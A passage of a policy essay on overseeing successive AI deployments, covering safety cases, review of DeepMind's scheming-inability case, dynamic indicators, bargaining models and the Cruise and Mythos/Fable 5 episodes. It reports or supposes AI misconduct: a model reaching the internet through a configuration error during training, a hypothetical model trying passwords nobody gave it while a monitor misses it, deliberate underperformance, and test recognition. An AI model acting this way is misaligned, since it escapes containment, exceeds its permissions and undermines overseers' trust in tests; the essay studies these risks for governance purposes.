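| A new tool or a new kind of user | Every claim about what the model can reach or who uses it, then the top-level claim |
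| The model can now do something the developer had argued it couldn't | The full case |
| An incident that should have been impossible if the case was right | The full case |
| Signs that the model recognises tests | The full case, because all the test results are in doubt |

Further training is the hardest change to classify because it can affect almost any ability. A practical answer is to repeat every test after each update and reopen the argument if the results change. OpenAI planned something similar in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that the company wanted automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews, to keep up with frequent updates. But repeated tests find only the dangers their writers thought of. The overseer should therefore also reopen the full case on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a year, even if nothing seems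 to have changed.

### What outside reviewers found in DeepMind's case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. It offered test results as evidence that Gemini didn't have both.

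*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each worked on it for about a day a week over three months. Together they had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the review began and could comment on a draft at the end.

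The review team used a method called Assurance 2.0, which divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. Each reviewer first read the case alone, so that nobody would adopt a colleague's view. The team then drew up its own list of ways severe harm could occur, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases against the most important parts of the argument.

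The reviewers lacked some basic facts. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on Gemini's deployment or had written it as research. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also didn't know whether "internal deployment" meant within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

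The reviewers' strongest objection concerned the need for stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the ordinary checks without anyone hiding it. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' threshold, so CrowdStrike is the better example. Both were accidents, so they are weaker evidence about a model that is trying to cause harm, but they show that ordinary oversight can let through a change with severe consequences.

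The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did poorly on these particular tasks, but only weak support for the claim DeepMind needed, that Gemini lacked the abilities in real use. Of the five stealth tests, two meaningfully supported DeepMind's conclusion and two were weak evidence against it. In one test, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without being detected. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out that Gemini was deliberately doing badly.

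For a series of requests, the most important finding is that DeepMind expected the case to hold for "immediate successors" within four months but didn't tie this expectation to anything measurable. Developers are working to give their models better planning and more awareness of their situation, because customers want both. If a case depends on a model lacking an ability that the developer is trying to add, the case may well be false for the next version.

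The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it as research. They praised the company for publishing the case and making its argument unusually explicit, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. The six reviewers found many of the main problems when they first read the case separately. An overseer that can't spare four person-months could get much of the benefit by asking several experienced people to read a case separately and then compare notes.

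The reviewers want developers to supply much more than a published paper. Their main requests are:

- the decision the case is meant to support, and the exact version of the system
- a description of the whole system and its setting, including tools, monitors, users and the people who can intervene
- a log of known hazards, with targets for reducing each risk and an estimate of what remains
- the full design of each test, including its thresholds and any measures against deliberate underperformance
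- the weakest parts of the argument, and the changes that would make it invalid
- access to run tests independently, or at least representative logs and examples of failures

The developer should sign the safety case as a company rather than have named employees sign it, because criticism is easier to give and accept when it isn't aimed at a colleague. If some details must stay secret, the reviewers ask the developer to acknowledge that these details exist and to show them to trusted outsiders.

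### A claim about versions that don't exist yet

In an August 2026 trial, described in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to build on DeepMind's safety case. They invented a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. A team of four, with two others in support, worked on the case for twelve weeks.

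The team first tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case as a ready-made component, but it didn't fit. DeepMind had relied on oversight inside Google, which a customer doesn't get when it buys the model. The case's $1 billion threshold was also far too high for RobotCorp, which wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team withdrew the inherited assumption that oversight that works on employees also works on an AI, because nobody could measure whether it was true. They replaced it with a claim that RobotCorp's checks would catch a stated share of attempts by a stated kind of attacker. Four of the ten known objections to the oversight argument then no longer applied. Reviewers of any follow-up case can likewise ask what result would prove an inherited claim wrong.

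RobotCorp's top-level claim is that the agent, "and any updates to it over the next 3 months", will cause unacceptable harm in that time with a probability below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty, over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. The team divided the allowance:

| Cause of harm | Share of the allowance |
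|---|---|
| People who misuse the agent | 1 in 20,000 |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

The team developed only the branch on scheming, which splits into harm through the robots' code and harm through RobotCorp's own systems, such as its finances. In the draft, harm through the code already takes up the whole 1 in 40,000, leaving nothing for harm through RobotCorp's systems. Barrett and colleagues note that they hadn't yet decided how to divide the figure between the two.

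The claim covers future versions without predicting what they'll be like. It applies to a stated combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can only propose code changes, not add them to the product, until RobotCorp has repeated its checks. So for the next three months, RobotCorp is claiming that no unchecked version will be able to add code to the product.

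This makes the safety case depend on the repeated checks. Suppose the agent gets six updates in three months, each with a 1% chance of being dangerous, and the checks catch 95% of dangerous versions. The chance that a dangerous version gets through is about 0.3%, or 30 in 10,000. The robots' physical limits would then have to prevent harm in 29 of those 30 cases to meet the target, and even that would leave no room for harm from any other cause. A developer that wants approval for future versions should therefore have to show how often its repeated checks miss a dangerous version.

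RobotCorp couldn't show that. The team hadn't derived the figure of 1 in 10,000 from anything and had gathered no evidence for the new controls. Instead of asking whether to deploy the agent, the team asked whether to pay for more work on the controls. The trial shows that someone can write a clear claim about future versions, but not that anyone can support one at this level of risk. If the company renewed the claim every three months for ten years, the total risk could reach about 0.4%, so the overseer would still need a limit for the whole series.

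### Indicators that show when a case has expired

RobotCorp's rule responds to changes that the company makes itself. A case can also expire because attackers get better or customers find new uses. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues propose linking claims to indicators, which are measurements with a threshold. They took the idea from work on driverless cars. When an indicator crosses its threshold, software flags the claim and whatever depends on it, and people then revise the case. For M2, this could look as follows:

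| Claim | Indicator | What flags the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring stops attackers | Success rate of hired attackers each month | More than 1% |
| Staff can check every alert | Alerts still open at the end of the day | More than 20 |
| M2 stays within its permissions | Attempts to use a password nobody gave it | A single attempt |

With indicators that track whether earlier claims still hold, the overseer would learn in March that a claim had failed, instead of at the next request in July. The indicators also show which old claims to reopen first. The overseer should receive the readings directly, because a developer with an upcoming launch has a motive to delay reporting bad readings until they improve.

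False alarms become a problem when a case has many indicators. If there are 30 indicators and each gives a false alarm in 1% of months, about one month in four will have at least one false alarm. An alarm should therefore trigger a quick check before anyone reopens the full case, unless the possible harm is so large that waiting is dangerous.

An indicator can also miss an important change. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, for its proposed capability limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If M2 improved in that way, an indicator based on perplexity would not change. Cârlan and colleagues concede that their system doesn't establish whether the original argument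 was correct. If nobody thought of a danger, the safety case would contain no claim or indicator for it.

### The case against the system

A developer that has spent a year on M2 wants to believe that it's safe, and will find supporting evidence more convincing than it should. A risk case counters this confirmation bias, because somebody else starts from the opposite conclusion. For M2, it might read:

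- Claim: within a year, M2 will probably leak a customer's confidential data.
- Sub-claims: M2 works for hours with customers' passwords, and the new monitor doesn't reliably notice when it exceeds its permissions.
- Evidence: in internal use, M2 twice tried passwords that nobody had given it, and the monitor missed both attempts.

A reviewer who checked M's April case line by line could have missed that it left out what the model might do unprompted, but someone trying to show that the model is dangerous would consider unprompted behavior early.

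Feakins and colleagues object that safety engineers have already considered risk cases and that Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected them. They add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, whereas Clymer and colleagues recommended in 2024 that reviewers of AI systems read the two side by side. The best reply is that an overseer can keep the safety case, with the burden of proof on the developer, and use the risk case only to test it. The counter-cases against DeepMind's argument tested it this way and produced specific objections about testing, human oversight and the company's internal processes. But nobody has compared such a review with one without counter-cases, so it's unclear how much they add.

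Risk cases are biased too, because someone whose job is to find faults will find some in any system. The overseer can ask both sides which facts would change their conclusion, and spend its inspection budget on checking those facts. The writer of the risk case should also have to address the fallback, M. If M has the same fault as M2, that fault is a reason to fix or withdraw both, but not to prefer M.

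### Requests to continue training

A developer can also need approval to continue training. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results.) Eight days earlier, one of OpenAI's models had used a configuration error to reach the internet during training. The pause in training that followed lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

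The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three kinds of safeguard that such a case should cover:

- Alignment: developers shouldn't reward models for cheating on tasks. They should also track whether a model recognises tests, and set levels at which this blocks the run.
- Containment: developers should isolate the training environment and let intermediate versions of the model attack it, to find gaps.
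- Monitoring: a live system should detect harmful actions, alert a person on call and pause the run before harm occurs. The developer should keep the records where nobody can alter them.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should review the case, and each should be able to veto the run. Those in charge of the training should answer for the case in their performance reviews. The developer should also be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model's output, for instance as training data or to grade other models. Then, if somebody finds a fault in M after M2 has learned from its output, the reviewer will know which claims in M2's follow-up case to reopen.

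OpenAI concedes that it hasn't reached the standard of a full safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It says these cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

That concession also weakens a common kind of evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI held back its largest planned run while smaller ones provided evidence of alignment. Starting small is sensible, but if new behaviour emerges at each level, good behaviour in a small run is weaker evidence of how a large one will behave. A case for continuing should therefore name the points at which the developer will stop and test again, instead of relying on the small runs to justify the whole large one.

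Reviewers can check some monitoring claims with simple arithmetic. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's August targets allowed 30 minutes to raise an alert and another 30 for staff to pause the activity if they couldn't show that the alert was false. By November the company could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家. If the August targets still applied, a harmful action could continue for about an hour before anyone gave that instruction. This monitoring supports a claim that staff could stop slow harms, but not a claim that they could stop a model that needs ten minutes to copy data to an outside server.

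The September guidelines don't cover deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and then to external use. During training, the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Once people use the model, it relies more on the model's alignment and the controls around it. A follow-up case therefore has to replace some of the earlier case's claims completely. For example, a training case can rest on the model having no live internet access, but employees may later let the same model use the internet and the company's messages and code.

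### Whether safety cases suit AI at all

Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases written only after development can become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm a decision. They want developers to keep a log of hazards from the start, reduce each risk through design, and record who accepts the remaining risk. They also criticise proposals for a separate case for each stage of development, because the stages affect each other. OpenAI's training guidelines are open to the same criticism.

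One argument for late cases is that AI developers can't yet design safety in as aircraft engineers do. They can't calculate what a model will know if they remove certain texts from its training data, the way an engineer can calculate how thick a part must be. Tests of the finished model will therefore probably remain the main evidence. Another argument is that an overseer whose powers begin at release can't supervise earlier choices, though it can still ask about them. If M2's case listed the hazards found in M and what the developer changed in training because of each, the overseer would at least see whether the developer had learned from the first model.

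The alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries instead that safety cases are bad for clear thinking, and he thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a good case consists largely of evidence collected throughout development. That's persuasive for a good case, but it doesn't remove the temptation to write a bad one. An overseer can make a bad case harder to write by asking for the evidence against each claim as well as for it.

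A more basic objection is that the method works in aviation and nuclear power because engineers there have decades of failure data, agreed standards and parts that behave predictably, while frontier AI has none of these. Safety cases for systems that could cause severe harm typically need to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and the DeepMind reviewers know of no way to do that by testing a system whose inner workings nobody understands. Feakins and colleagues expect many numerical methods to work poorly for AI, and note that AI doesn't yet have the industry standards from which other engineers derive safety requirements.

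The best reply is that a safety case can be useful without such a number. Engineers in other industries also use qualitative arguments, and the DeepMind review found important gaps without estimating a probability. Parts of an AI system can also be conventional. RobotCorp planned hard limits on its robots that no code from the agent could override, and engineers know how to test those. An overseer can give most weight to these safeguards, but they offer little protection when the model's answer is itself harmful, such as instructions for a weapon. For those risks, the objection largely stands, and an overseer shouldn't approve a step just because a developer's safety case estimates a very low probability of harm.

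## Keeping the ability to refuse and to withdraw approval

An overseer that approves M on an imperfect safety case may find out months later that the case was wrong. By then, saying no may cost far more than it would have at the start, for several reasons:

- Customers depend on M. A firm that has dismissed its translators can't get them back overnight.
- The developer has more revenue and more allies. It can pay for lawyers, and its customers will complain to the politicians who set the overseer's budget.
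- Rivals have matched the release. Withdrawing M then does less good, because anyone who wants to misuse it can turn to a similar model.
- Outsiders may have copied M's weights, and nobody can recall the copies.

Most of these make it harder to withdraw M than to refuse M2, since customers keep M if the overseer refuses M2. But the developer can make M2 harder to refuse by announcing that it will switch M off in December whether or not M2 is approved. Refusing M2 would then leave customers with neither model. The overseer can prevent this by approving M only if the developer agrees to keep supporting it for a fixed period.

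### When refusing costs something

In the earlier example on the line from 0 to 1, a developer that first asked for the overseer's ideal of 0.3 could get nothing more. Now suppose that approving 0.3 makes a later refusal as bad for the overseer as an outcome 0.2 away from its ideal. The overseer will then accept anything within 0.2 of its ideal, so the developer can get 0.5.

That is still less than the 0.6 it could have won with a single request at the start. The series wins more only if each new approval makes the next refusal costly again:

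| Position before the request | Overseer's loss if it refuses | Most it will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |

An overseer that would have refused 0.61 on the first day ends up approving full deployment.

Looking ahead helps if one refusal settles the matter. With deployment at 0.3, refusing full deployment means a loss of 0.2, while allowing it means a loss of 0.7, so the overseer should refuse. But if the developer can return every month and each refusal adds another loss of 0.2, four refusals add up to 0.8, which is more than the loss from giving in. An overseer that foresees this should refuse even 0.3 on the first day, when nobody depends on the system and the loss from having no deployment is only 0.3. So it can be reasonable to oppose a harmless first step because of what will follow. Limiting repeated requests would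 make the first step acceptable again.

### Concessions that make the other side stronger

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that divide a territory. In each round, state 1 claims a share *x*, and state 2 either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps everything, and fighting costs state 2 an amount *c*. State 1's chance of winning, *p*, depends on the share it held in the previous round. Both sides value the next round at δ times the current one.

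State 2 accepts a claim if a round of peace, followed by the option of fighting from a weaker position, is at least as good as fighting now:

(1 − *p*(*x*ₜ₋₁))/(1 − δ) − *c* ≤ (1 − *x*ₜ) + δ[(1 − *p*(*x*ₜ))/(1 − δ) − *c*]

If state 1's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, it can take another *c*(1 − δ)² of the territory every round. With *c* = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, that is half a percentage point. Starting from an equal division, state 1 holds all the territory after 100 rounds, and there is never a war because no single loss is worth fighting over. If territory had no effect on military strength, state 1 would take five percentage points once and then stop.

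The process can also stop on its own. If extra territory shifts the odds only half as much, state 1's share in this example settles at 60%, almost regardless of where it started. If extra territory shifts the odds more strongly, the weaker state loses nearly everything. If a small concession would cause a sudden jump in strength, such as by letting an army cross a river, state 2 may prefer to fight. Both sides would then be better off if state 1 could credibly promise not to exploit its new position, but it can't. Powell (2006) traces preventive wars and first strikes to the same mechanism.

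For an overseer, the equivalent of war is an open fight over withdrawing approval, with lawsuits and appeals to legislators. Fearon's argument applies if each approval improves the developer's chances in that fight, the fight is expensive, and the developer can't make a binding promise to stop asking for more. It applies only to deployment beyond the level the overseer considers ideal, because the overseer gains from wider deployment up to that level and so concedes nothing by approving it.

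The overseer, or the legislature that created it, can also change the odds of winning a dispute with the developer. If a fixed levy funds the overseer and the law puts the burden of proof on the developer, another hundred customers will hardly affect who wins. The developer will then probably stop making demands sooner. The overseer should save its hardest refusals for steps that would shift the odds suddenly, such as publishing M's weights or building M into an army's command system.

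### When the overseer may change

In Fearon's model, the two sides stay the same and only their strength changes. *Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2017) studies what happens when an election may replace either the agenda-setter or the veto player, while today's agreement stays in force until a new one replaces it.

Suppose the fallback is 0.2, the overseer's ideal is 0.3, and the developer wants as much deployment as possible. Next year a new government will appoint either a permissive overseer with an ideal of 0.5 or a strict one with an ideal of 0.1.

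| What the developer wins this year | Position next year with a permissive overseer | Position next year with a strict overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, the most it can get | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Nothing more than 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A permissive overseer is more dissatisfied with 0.2 than with 0.4, so it will accept a larger step from 0.2. If next year's decision will stand for four years, the developer does better by waiting when the chance of a permissive overseer is above 62.5%.

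Buisseret and Bernhardt find that an agenda-setter holds back when the future agenda-setter and veto player will probably want to move policy in the same direction, and presses on when they will probably block each other. It may hold back even if both would move policy away from what it wants. For example, suppose deployment is at 0.4 and the overseer's ideal is 0.2. An opponent of all deployment who gained control of the agenda could persuade the overseer to go back to 0. If deployment were at 0.2 instead, the overseer would refuse any cut.

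An overseer that plans ahead may approve more than it would like because it fears what its successor will approve. In the example, if the permissive overseer is certain to take over, leaving the fallback at 0.2 leads to 0.8 next year. Today's overseer would rather approve 0.5, which its successor will want to keep. The developer can exploit this fear to get 0.6 immediately, whereas an overseer that thought only about this year would approve no more than 0.4.

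The same reasoning sometimes leads people to oppose small steps in a direction they favour. Buisseret and Bernhardt recall that left-wing Labour politicians helped defeat their own government's reform of the House of Lords in 1969 because they wanted to abolish the chamber and feared that a modest reform would help it survive.

This model fits when the overseer's leadership may soon change and refusing doesn't get harder with each approval. A developer that asks for little in the year before an election may therefore be waiting for a better time to ask rather than being cautious. If customers quickly come to depend on the system, Fearon's model fits better, because each approval then lets the developer win more the next time.

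### How Cruise won and lost San Francisco

California has two overseers for driverless taxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether the cars can drive safely, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses passenger service. By the summer of 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had built up three permissions in San Francisco:

| Service | Area | Hours |
|---|---|---|
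| Paid rides with a safety driver | Whole city | Any time |
| Free rides without a driver | Whole city | Any time |
| Paid rides without a driver | Parts of the city | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. |

In December 2022, Cruise asked to offer paid driverless rides throughout the city at all hours. The city's transport agencies wanted smaller steps, with no driverless service downtown or at peak times and a limit on how fast the fleet could grow. Over seven months, they had counted 92 unplanned stops reported through emergency calls, most involving Cruise cars.

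The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC’s Expanded Service* (2023) gives the reasons for turning the city down. The commission's 2020 decision on driverless taxis hadn't set an order of steps, and staff considered the city's protest an improper attempt to reopen that decision. The commission left the cars' technical safety to the DMV and set no limit on hours, area or fleet size. It considered the city's incident reports anecdotal and judged 790,000 miles of driving too few for a reliable accident rate.

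A decision made when the industry was much smaller became a reason not to slow it down later. The lack of data also counted against the city, although Cruise had claimed confidentiality for the operating data it gave the commission, so the public could see only redacted versions. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023), Commissioner John Reynolds acknowledged that the data to compare driverless cars with human drivers didn't exist yet. The commission approved the request on 10 August 2023 by three votes to one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023).

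On the evening of 2 October, a car hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise and the regulators disagree about how much of the video officials saw on 3 October. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage they saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise didn't mention the second movement. The DMV learned about that movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Transport Topics reported that Cruise insisted it had shown DMV officials the full video several times on 3 October.

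According to Cruise's summary of an outside law firm's investigation, Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video, but internet problems probably disrupted it in three meetings. Staff didn't mention the dragging because they expected the video to show it. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to its regulators. In a declaration filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2023), a CPUC staff member said that Cruise had neither shown nor offered any video on 3 October. The CPUC received the video on 19 October, two weeks after formally requesting it.

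On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing, immediately and with no end date. It found that the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Under the CPUC's 2020 decision, a DMV suspension automatically suspended the passenger permit too. Cruise then took its cars off the road across the United States. Fortune reported that General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of Cruise's staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

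The fines were small by comparison. Cruise paid the CPUC $112,500, which was the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days of withholding information, according to Claims Journal (2024). It had first offered $75,000. SFist (2024) reports that Cruise also paid the pedestrian $8 million, and that state regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation. Cruise later paid $500,000 to resolve a criminal case over what its managers had told the federal road-safety agency, according to *Cruise pays fine, avoids criminal case for automated vehicle accident* (Lee, 2024).

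If hiding an incident gained a company $1 million and the CPUC's fine were the only penalty, hiding it would pay unless the chance of discovery was above 90%.

A refusal in August might not have prevented the collision, because Cruise could already run driverless cars anywhere in the city at any hour as long as the rides were free. A cap on the fleet would have put fewer cars on the road. Direct access to the cars' recordings would have let both agencies see the dragging the next day, without relying on Cruise's presentation.

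### Waymo's expansion and California's new rules

Waymo received a permit for paid driverless rides on the same day as Cruise, under the same 2020 decision, and kept it when Cruise lost its own. In March 2024 the CPUC let Waymo expand to parts of Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula, and in November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger area across the state.

Waymo's growth isn't evidence that the rules were good, since Cruise worked under the same ones. Waymo's technology, its openness with regulators or luck may explain why it fared better. But Waymo's presence made it easier to suspend Cruise, because San Francisco would still have driverless taxis. An oversight body can create a similar alternative for AI by requiring that customers be able to move their work from M to a rival's model.

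California has since added milder measures than suspension. Since July 2026, a 2024 law, Assembly Bill 1777, has let police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Emergency services can also order a company to keep its cars out of an area. In April 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would let it restrict a company's fleet size, area or speed. An overseer that can only suspend everything or do nothing will often do nothing, so intermediate measures make it more likely to act.

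### Promises to pause that depend on rivals

Developers sometimes promise to refuse their own requests. Anthropic, for example, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic did delay a training run that November, so it may still pause voluntarily, but others can't count on it.

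OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and then announce the adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

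Clauses like these change the fallback, because the company's board compares a release with a world in which a rival has already released something similar. Suppose M2, with weaker safeguards than planned, would bring $12 million in benefits and $20 million in expected harm, a net loss of $8 million. Without a rival, refusing M2 avoids the whole loss. But suppose a rival has released a more dangerous model, which would cause a net loss of $13 million if all of M2's customers used it instead. The board should then approve M2 if more than about 62% of the customers would otherwise switch to the rival, and refuse it if fewer would. A company that wants to release M2 has a motive to assume that nearly all would switch.

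If every company had a clause like Anthropic's, none would be required to pause in a close race, because none would have a significant lead. OpenAI's conditions guard better against a race to the bottom, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

There is a fair argument for such exceptions. A careful company that stops alone may lose the market to a less careful one, and a pledge offers little protection if the company's managers would break it under pressure. An overseer with authority over all the rivals can improve the fallback by applying the same refusal to everyone. A company's board can't do that, though it can promise to pause if its competitors do too.

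### Tools for keeping withdrawal possible

| Tool | What it does for the overseer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval that expires | Forces a new decision on a fixed date | Customers can't plan, and the overseer may face a choice between a bad renewal and a sudden shutdown |
| Automatic trigger | Suspends or restricts use without a new vote | False alarms interrupt a safe service |
| Tested rollback | Returns users quickly to an earlier version | The developer has to maintain two versions and interrupt work for drills |
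| Cap on users | Limits how many people come to depend on the system | Others go without its benefits, and those inside the cap gain an advantage |
| Bond or liability | Makes money available for harm and for the cost of switching | Small developers may be unable to afford it |
| Irreversible steps last | Keeps later refusals meaningful | Useful research and independent copies arrive later |

Expiry can make dependence worse. Suppose approval of 0.3 lapses after a year, a refusal means a return to 0, and the shutdown leaves the overseer another 0.2 worse off. Refusing then leaves it 0.5 worse off in total, so the developer can win approval of as much as 0.8, compared with 0.5 if the old approval had no end date. It is therefore even more important that the overseer can renew an old permission on its own initiative. The approval should also set out a period for winding down the service.

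An automatic trigger is most useful when lobbying would delay a vote. Under the CPUC's rule, for example, a DMV suspension automatically ended passenger service too. But a trigger with a 2% chance of a false alarm each month has about a one in five chance of interrupting a safe service within a year. The overseer can reduce the disruption from false alarms by starting with a mild response, such as stopping new sign-ups, and reserving full suspension for signs of severe harm.

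A bond is money that the developer deposits when it gets approval and loses if it breaks the conditions. The overseer can also use it to pay customers' costs if it withdraws the system. If this cuts the cost of a refusal from 0.2 to 0.05, the developer can move the overseer only from 0.3 to 0.35. Neither a bond nor liability is enough for a catastrophe that would cost more than the developer owns.

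Leaving irreversible steps until last isn't always worthwhile. Suppose publishing M's weights would bring an extra $10 million a year if M is sound, but cause $100 million of harm if it has a serious fault. Suppose also that a year of use on the developer's own servers would reveal any fault. If the chance of a fault is 10%, waiting that year costs $9 million in expected benefits and avoids $10 million in expected harm, so it is just worthwhile, but at 5% it isn't. If the harm could be on the scale of a pandemic, even a very small chance of a fault would justify waiting.

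Withdrawal can itself hurt people, particularly if it happens suddenly, as when the US government cut off public access to Fable 5. Suppose a hospital uses M to check prescriptions, and M prevents ten serious errors a month but causes two. A fault then raises the number it causes to six, leaving a net benefit of four. If the hospital has nothing to replace M, shutting it down immediately results in four more serious errors a month than leaving it on. If the pharmacists have stayed in practice with the old method, which prevents seven a month, switching M off results in three fewer.

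The overseer should therefore require customers in such settings to keep an alternative and practise using it, for instance by working without M one day a month. This takes staff time, and customers lose some of M's benefit on those days. The developer should also rehearse the approved rollback from M2 to M with real customers, because files and software made for M2 may no longer work with M.

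## How the US government handled Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026

Between early April and early July 2026, US officials had to respond to a series of powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The sudden loss of Fable 5 was one episode in this period. No law required either company to ask for approval, so officials used objections, requests and one export-control order. They were still writing the general rules while they handled these cases.

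### Mythos Preview goes from 50 organisations to 200

In early April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software weaknesses with little human help, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The organisations were to use it to find and fix faults in important software. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release.

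Later that month Anthropic planned to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which draws on reports by Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal, reports two White House objections. Officials feared misuse, and unauthorised users had already got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without degrading the government's own use of the model. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that talks about additional partners were continuing, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

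Fear of misuse is a normal reason for an overseer to object. The worry about computing power is a customer's reason, since the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using Mythos. A government that uses a product has a motive unrelated to safety for limiting others' access, so it should state its objections as an overseer separately from its objections as a customer and let the developer answer each.

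The objection didn't block the expansion for long. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, more than twice as many as it had first proposed. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they were based in more than 15 countries, and each had to meet the company's security requirements before it got access. Anthropic wrote that it had spent several weeks working with its partners, the security industry, maintainers of open-source software and the US government, but it didn't mention the objection. Neither side has said publicly whether officials withdrew the objection, dropped it in exchange for conditions or stopped pressing it.

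### The executive order of 2 June

On the same day, President Trump signed the executive order that provides for voluntary reviews. He had cancelled the signing of an earlier version on 21 May because he disliked parts of the text and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, PBS reported.

The order, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces in full, gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for testing what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefence, and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA would use the testing process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and choose early users together with officials.

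The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", and the order provides for no second review before general release. For the invented model M, the government could examine the April request for forty partners but not the July request for everyone. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the 30 days as coming before public release, and the framework that officials later wrote may provide for a review at that point. The designation also depends only on cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology.

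The order rules out mandatory licensing only under its own section on frontier models, and it leaves intact every power that agencies already have under other laws. One such power lets the Commerce Department require licenses for exports, and the department used it ten days after Trump signed the order.

### Fable 5 is released, suspended and restored

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public. Its classifiers, which are small AI systems, checked each conversation for dangerous requests, and if they found one, the older model Opus 4.8 answered instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for Glasswing partners.

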